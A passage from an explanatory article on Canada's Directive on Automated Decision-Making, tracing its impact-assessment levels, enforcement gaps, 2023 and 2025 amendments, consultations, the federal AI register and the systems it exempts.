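The department also decides what access restrictions to place on the code it releases, which could make the release much less public than it sounds. These exceptions are broad enough to cover Karlin's concern about fraud. The department running the flood program could probably withhold the code containing its $1,000 threshold, because the Act protects audit techniques when disclosure would undermine the audits. Oversight bodies could still examine the code, much as the white paper had proposed.

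### One application at two levels

The caregiver benefit shows how levels II and III differ for an applicant. Suppose the benefit pays $500 a month to people who do no more than 20 hours of paid work a week. The software compares each application with employment records and recommends granting or refusing it. A woman who left a 30-hour-a-week job two months ago applies by phone. Her record still lists the job, so the software recommends refusing her application.

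Say the department has earned 37 mitigation points, and the system is at level II. Before launch, the department completes the AIA, sets up its bias tests and monitoring, assesses the security risks and consults its lawyers. It has one expert review the system and gives its employees documentation on how the system works. Nobody above the program's management has to approve the launch.

Under the 2019 rules, the department posts a notice on the program's website, which someone applying by phone may never see. No human has to look at her file. The department could let the software's recommendations take effect automatically, although it would first have to update the AIA, and full automation might raise its score. If the department refuses her, it must tell her how to challenge the decision, but it has to explain the decision only if she asks. The explanation would tell her about the 30 hours,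 and she could then prove that she left the job. Without it, she may assume that she isn't eligible.

Now say the department has earned 36 mitigation points, and the system is at level III. One expert reviewer is still enough, but the department also needs a backup plan, its employees must complete training courses, and the deputy head must approve the system before launch. The website must describe how the system works, not just mention that it exists. An officer must make the final decision on the woman's application. If the officer refuses her, the explanation must come with the refusal, so she learns about the outdated record without having to ask.

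The officer may catch the mistake first. The directive sets no minimum time for considering a case. An officer who handles 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. That is enough time to see that 30 is more than 20, but probably not enough to call a former employer.

The applicant gets less protection from the department with the better mitigation score. Good data checks and audits should reduce the number of wrong refusals, which is an argument for this arrangement, but they don't help a person who is still wrongly refused and doesn't know why. Explaining a refusal takes little work once the department has recorded its reasons, and the 2021 change at level II was right.

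### When a department breaks the rules

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, a senior official one rank below the deputy head, is responsible for meeting the requirements unless the deputy head names someone else. If the department fails to comply, the Treasury Board can take any measure allowed by the Financial Administration Act that it considers appropriate. The directive lists no specific penalties but refers to a general government framework on compliance, which has separate appendices on consequences for institutions and for individuals.

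The directive does not automatically shut down a system that lacks an AIA or cancel the decisions the system has made. It also gives applicants no procedure for complaining that a department skipped its peer review. An applicant could argue in court that the process was unfair, perhaps citing the directive as evidence of what the government considers proper, but she would be relying on the law of procedural fairness.

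Under the 2019 text, a department could also seek an exception to any provision from the Chief Information Officer, who could grant it after consulting the Enterprise Architecture Review Board. Under the June 2018 draft, that board would have approved level II and III systems. The directive doesn't require the officer to publish these exceptions. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the officer's staff maintain the AIA, and they both help departments answer its questions and oversee their compliance.

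## How the directive has worked since 2020

Departments were slow to publish assessments. By February 2021, ten months after the directive began to apply to new systems, they had published one AIA. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* reports five in 2022. In the review, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on the secretariat's data and AI policy team, suggested that the number was low because the directive left out older systems and the pandemic had pulled staff onto other work. Many institutions may also not have known about the directive or realized that it applied to them.

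The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat documented more than 300 federal AI projects in 2019–20, but many were probably too old for the directive to cover or had nothing to do with decisions about people, so comparing the five with that total doesn't give a compliance rate. Without a count of the systems that needed an AIA, the public could not tell how many departments had skipped one. The secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive by then. Departments also rate their own systems. *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a guide by the consultancy Button, lists this and the lack of independent enforcement among the directive's gaps.

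### A visa system and a hiring campaign

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has published an AIA for the software it uses to sort visitor visa applications from abroad, and rated the software level II. The software applies rules that the department developed partly from officers' past decisions. It can approve a routine applicant's eligibility without an officer, but an officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible, for example whether they have a criminal record. The software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal.

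That last limit prevents the worst kind of automated error, but the software can still treat people unequally. Applicants it doesn't approve wait for an officer, as people with large claims do in the flood program. If officers were too quick to doubt applicants from one country in the past, rules based on their decisions could make more of that country's applicants wait. An AIA gives a lawyer or journalist enough information to ask whether this is happening, but not enough to establish it, because it consists of the department's own answers.

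National Defence did not complete an AIA when it used automated tools to recruit executives in a campaign meant to make the senior ranks more diverse. According to Bitar and colleagues, software used behavioural assessments to shortlist candidates and preset criteria to match them with vacancies. The directive did not then cover internal services such as hiring, so it protected people applying for fishing permits but not those applying for federal jobs.

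Having a human make the final choice would not have been much of a safeguard, because that person would never see the candidates the software left off the shortlist. Bitar and colleagues also cited an experimental Amazon hiring tool that learned from a decade of résumés, most of them from men, and marked down qualifications associated with women. A tool like that could have defeated the purpose of a diversity campaign.

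Critics had objected to the directive's limits from the start. In *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine* (2019), the legal scholar Michael Karanicolas praised its transparency rules but wanted a wider scope and a complaints procedure. The secretariat has since done a good deal to widen the scope but much less to provide a complaints procedure.

### The third review and the 2023 amendments

The directive originally required a review every six months, which proved unworkable because the amendments from the first review took over 18 months to finalize. The second review produced only guidance. The third, which Bitar and colleagues began in 2022, led to the largest changes since 2019.

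Their main concern was the exclusion of internal services. They also found that the word "recommend" was confusing departments, which could conclude that software with a smaller role was exempt. The team intended to cover anything that might influence a decision, even a program that only reads the text in an applicant's documents.

Another gap was that departments had to test a system's data for bias but not its model, the set of patterns the software learns from that data. Accurate data can still produce an unfair model. Suppose a model built from correct records is right for 98% of 950 applicants who live in cities and 60% of 50 who live in remote communities. It makes 39 mistakes in total, so it is 96% accurate overall, but 20 of those mistakes affect the 50 remote applicants.

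The rules on publication and peer review also had gaps. Departments had to publish their AIAs but had no deadline, so they could wait until long after a system had started making decisions. Peer reviews did not have to happen before launch, and departments did not have to publish anything about them.

The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) took effect on April 25, 2023. Departments had until October 25, 2023, to bring new systems into line and until April 25, 2024, to do the same for existing ones.

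| Subject | Before | After April 25, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal services | Not covered | Covered, including hiring, performance management and security screening |
| Software's role | Makes or recommends a decision | Makes a decision or "a related assessment" |
| Bias testing | Data only | Data and model |
| AIA | No deadline for publication | Published before launch |
| Peer review | No duty to publish and no set time | Full review or plain-language summary published before launch |
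| Explanation | "Meaningful," with no definition | Must cover a list of points and mention recourse where appropriate |
| Review of the directive | Every six months | Every two years, or when the Chief Information Officer asks |

The peer review rule is probably the most valuable of these for outsiders, who can now read at least a summary of the expert's findings. The Government of Canada also added questions to the AIA about why a department wants to automate and how the system might affect people with disabilities.

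Bitar and colleagues had proposed that departments' explanations describe the software's role, the training data and client data it used, how it processed that data and what it produced. In the caregiver example, such an explanation would point the woman to her outdated employment record.

The amendments did not give people a right to opt out of automated processing. Bitar and colleagues noted that European data protection law has such a right for some fully automated decisions, and suggested that Canada might need legislation to create one. The secretariat had left the same question open in the 2018 white paper.

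### The fourth review

By fall 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat was concerned with whether departments were following the directive. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), officials proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister sign a report before a system launched, confirming that it met the directive's requirements. The secretariat would receive these reports and publish an annual summary.

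Officials also wanted departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where an employee overrode the software, and to use these records to fix problems. Recourse would have to be "timely, effective, and easy to access." Agents of Parliament would lose their exemption. Departments would no longer have to release source code. The secretariat proposed this last change for consistency, because the government had already withdrawn its general duty to release code, and not because of the fraud that had worried Karlin.

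The most ambitious proposal was to ban certain uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, making decisions based on emotions that AI had inferred without human oversight, and taking police action solely because software predicted a crime. Officials planned to put the bans in a separate Treasury Board directive on service and digital matters, and to add a related requirement to the policy above it.

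The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) reported that it had completed the review and published the updates in June 2025. Departments had until June 2026 to comply, according to Button. Later official pages indicate which proposals took effect, with varying certainty:

| Proposal | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Senior approval of the AIA | In force | The secretariat's October 2025 instructions cite a duty to "review, approve and update" AIAs |
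| Signed compliance report | Very probably in force | The instructions cite a second reporting clause, with the number officials had proposed for this one |
| Monitoring for effects on human rights | In force | IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*, from an advertising trade body, includes it in a summary of the updated directive |
| Record of complaints and overrides | Probably in force | The directive has two new clauses between those on monitoring and gender-based analysis, where officials had proposed to put it |
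| End of the duty to release source code | Probably in force | The clause number that held this duty now covers access to proprietary software |
| Coverage of agents of Parliament | Probably in force | The secretariat's June 2025 guide on scope names other exclusions but not this one |
| Banned uses | Not in force as of August 2025 | The renumbered policy and directive have no clause for them |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Policy on Service and Digital* (2025) lists every old clause number with its new one. Officials added a definition of an AI system to the rules, but neither of the bans they had proposed, on unacceptable uses and undue risks, appears in the list.

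The signed report makes it harder for a senior official to claim ignorance of a system's problems, but it is still a self-assessment because the official who signs it also runs the program. The annual summary could be more useful because it would count the systems that departments believe the directive covers, though it would miss any system that a department had wrongly decided was exempt.

The complaint records partly provide what Karanicolas wanted. If 40 applicants complain about the same outdated employment records, the department now has to notice the pattern. But neither review proposed an independent body to hear complaints that a department had broken the directive.

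Officials also lengthened the AIA. The version that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published in October 2025 has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 75. The impact of the decision now accounts for up to 52 points and the type of decision for up to 8. A system with the maximum in both areas and nothing elsewhere would therefore score 60 of 169, or 36%, compared with 39% under the earlier version, and would still be at level II. Officials added more questions about harm but did not solve Corriveau's scoring problem, because they added even more points elsewhere. They still tell departments to choose the lowest score when they don't know an answer.

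### How open the reviews were

The secretariat consulted more people outside government in the later reviews than it had in the spring of 2018. In 2022 it consulted over 30 groups on the third review and posted its papers on the government's wiki. For the fourth, it posted the proposals there with a survey open until January 8, 2025.

The later reviews also gave readers better material. Officials set out proposed changes beforehand and explained many of them, whereas the 2018 change log recorded edits after officials had made them, often without a reason. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) puts the existing and proposed wording side by side, so readers could quickly find the clause that affected them and object to it. Nobody signed the 2018 drafts, but Bitar, Hall and Deshaies signed their report and noted that it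 gave their team's position, not the government's.

One outside contribution can also be traced. The secretariat's guide to peer review builds on work by Kelly Bronson, Jason Millar and their laboratory, according to the University of Ottawa's *Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar contributed to the development of the federal* guide. This was expert advice on guidance rather than a public comment that changed a rule, but no edit to the 2018 drafts can be traced as clearly.

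Advocacy groups could use the process to ask for far more than officials had proposed. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) called for continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The group wanted safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. Such safeguards would be a heavy burden for software that sorts permit applications, but less so for a system that could wrongly deport someone.

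The advantage of the 2018 process was that outsiders could comment while officials were still deciding what kind of rule to write. In the reviews, they were mostly responding to amendments the secretariat had already chosen. Participants in the 2022 consultation asked for a standard participation process. With one, they could have known in advance who would be consulted, at what stage, and whether they would get an answer.

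### The AI register and the systems outside the directive

In November 2025 the government released its first register of federal AI systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues analyzed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. They counted the systems by features such as user, vendor and stage of development. They then coded what each description included or left out about the algorithm, the procedures around it and the discretion of the people using it.

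Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems in the register were for internal use, mainly to improve efficiency. Departments described what the technology could do but rarely the judgment, training and handling of uncertainty it required of employees. The researchers concluded that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" rather than "contestable decision-making."

The criticism is fair, but it applies to the register and not necessarily to the systems, since a department that didn't mention training may still have trained its employees. The coding also involved a good deal of judgment. One author did the first round, and the team resolved disagreements by discussion without measuring how often coders agreed. The count of internal systems is more reliable, although it depends on what departments reported.

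The study can't be used to determine how many of the 409 systems the directive covers, because none of the register fields that Das and colleagues list records whether a system helps to make an administrative decision or has an AIA. The 86% figure doesn't help either, because the directive has covered internal tools that screen résumés since 2023 but doesn't cover public chatbots that only direct people to government websites. The register would be much more useful if each entry linked to the system's AIA or included a sentence on why the system doesn't need one.

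A system can fall outside the directive for several reasons, the first being that the directive does not cover the institution that uses it. In its June 2025 guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat estimated that the directive covers about 97 institutions. These include National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces. The Canada Revenue Agency is also excluded, because of the law that created it. This is a serious omission, since Button describes the agency as one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making software.

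Software from before April 2020 also remains exempt unless a department significantly changes it, for example by upgrading its analysis or using it on a new group of clients. Routine maintenance and security patches don't count. The directive doesn't cover research that affects no real clients, but under the guide, a pilot counts as production when its results contribute to decisions about actual people. This closes the loophole in the 2019 definition of a test environment.

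National security systems are also exempt, although the secretariat advises departments to follow every requirement that would not harm national security. Many systems, such as spam filters and tools that summarize the news, don't affect anyone's rights, privileges or interests.

The hardest boundary to apply is between carrying out a clear legal rule and using judgment. The guide places software that only carries out such a rule outside the directive, even if it affects who gets a benefit. A program that rejects applicants under 18 is therefore exempt if a regulation plainly sets that age. The flood program's $1,000 threshold would probably be covered because officials used their own judgment to choose it.

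This spares departments a lot of paperwork for simple calculations. But a department could have skipped the directive's testing and monitoring for the program with the mistyped age limit, because the rule the program was supposed to apply needed no judgment.

### Influence abroad

Bitar and colleagues wrote that public bodies in other jurisdictions had drawn on the directive as a best practice, but they did not name any. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the British House of Lords, said that a UK bill on public authorities' use of algorithms drew on the directive. If passed, such a bill would have the force of statute, which Canada's directive lacks.
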